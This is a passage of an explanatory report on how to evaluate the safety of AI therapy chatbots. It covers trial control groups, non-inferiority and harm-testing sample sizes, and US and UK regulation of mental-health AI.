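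### What to compare an AI helper with

Whether a rate of harm is high or low depends on the comparison. Each control group answers a different question:

| Control group | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Whether using the helper now is better than waiting for it | People who are waiting may put off seeking other help, which makes the helper look safer |
| No offer of help | What changes when people get access to the helper | Many will use another chatbot anyway |
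| Human therapist | Whether the helper is as safe as therapy | Many users would never have seen a therapist |
| Chatbot that only makes conversation | Whether the therapeutic content adds anything | Both groups face any harm that comes from confiding in a machine |
| Previous version | Whether an update made things worse | Both versions may have the same fault |

For public policy, comparing the product with no offer of help is probably the most informative, because it comes closest to showing what would happen if the product didn't exist. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the previous version.

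*When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (Kabrel, 2025) sets out conditions for treating AI and human therapy as interchangeable. Researchers would have to compare them directly in non-inferiority trials and follow clients for at least 6 to 12 months, whereas current chatbot trials often stop after 6 to 8 weeks. Other trials should include a control chatbot that talks without offering therapy. Participants should come from ordinary clinics and include people with severe or multiple disorders, unless the developer limits its claims to something like mild depression. People would also have to keep using the chatbot outside trials, and it would have to fit into existing health services.

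Some of Kabrel's conditions are harder to meet. He doubts that a chatbot can repair a rupture in the alliance or bring about changes beyond symptoms, such as becoming able to form close friendships. He acknowledges that human therapy doesn't always achieve such changes either.

A chatbot could match therapists' average results and still harm more people, so a non-inferiority trial should test for harm as well as benefit. Testing for harm requires a very large trial. If 5% of clients deteriorate with either helper, each group would need about 7,500 people to show that the chatbot's rate is less than one percentage point higher. The Swedish trial that compared AI feedback with therapists' feedback had 263 people in six groups.

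### What regulators require

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened its digital health advisers on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices in question as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that the advisers stressed that risks such as suicidal thoughts are hard to monitor and that long-term use could have its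 own effects.

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition by late September 2026. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for the maker of a mental health app, Moen (2026) found none among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list. Moen also says that nothing public had followed the advisers' meeting, but the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on 18 August about generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The paper covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards.

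The FDA proposes to judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that talks to suicidal people without supervision would rank high on both. But the Chamber wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would exempt most chatbots that people use this way. The agency received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*) and plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

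Some US states have moved faster, and Covington's *FDA to convene advisory committee meeting on genAI mental health devices* (2025) names Illinois as an example. A law Illinois passed in August 2025 prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed the same year, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number can't show which product is safer, because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when a chatbot gets better at noticing them.

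In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses the maker's stated purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device. An app offered as a treatment for depression is one, while a general assistant usually isn't. In both countries, device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have helped cause. A company that sells its chatbot as a companion or an all-purpose assistant generally has no such duty under medical device rules.

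Extending the duty to these products would help flag possible harm, but it would not show how common harm is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* explains that drug regulators advise against estimating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports. Many harmed users would also never connect their decline with a chatbot. After a credible report, a developer can run the same conversation another 3,000 times to find out how often the model gives the same advice.
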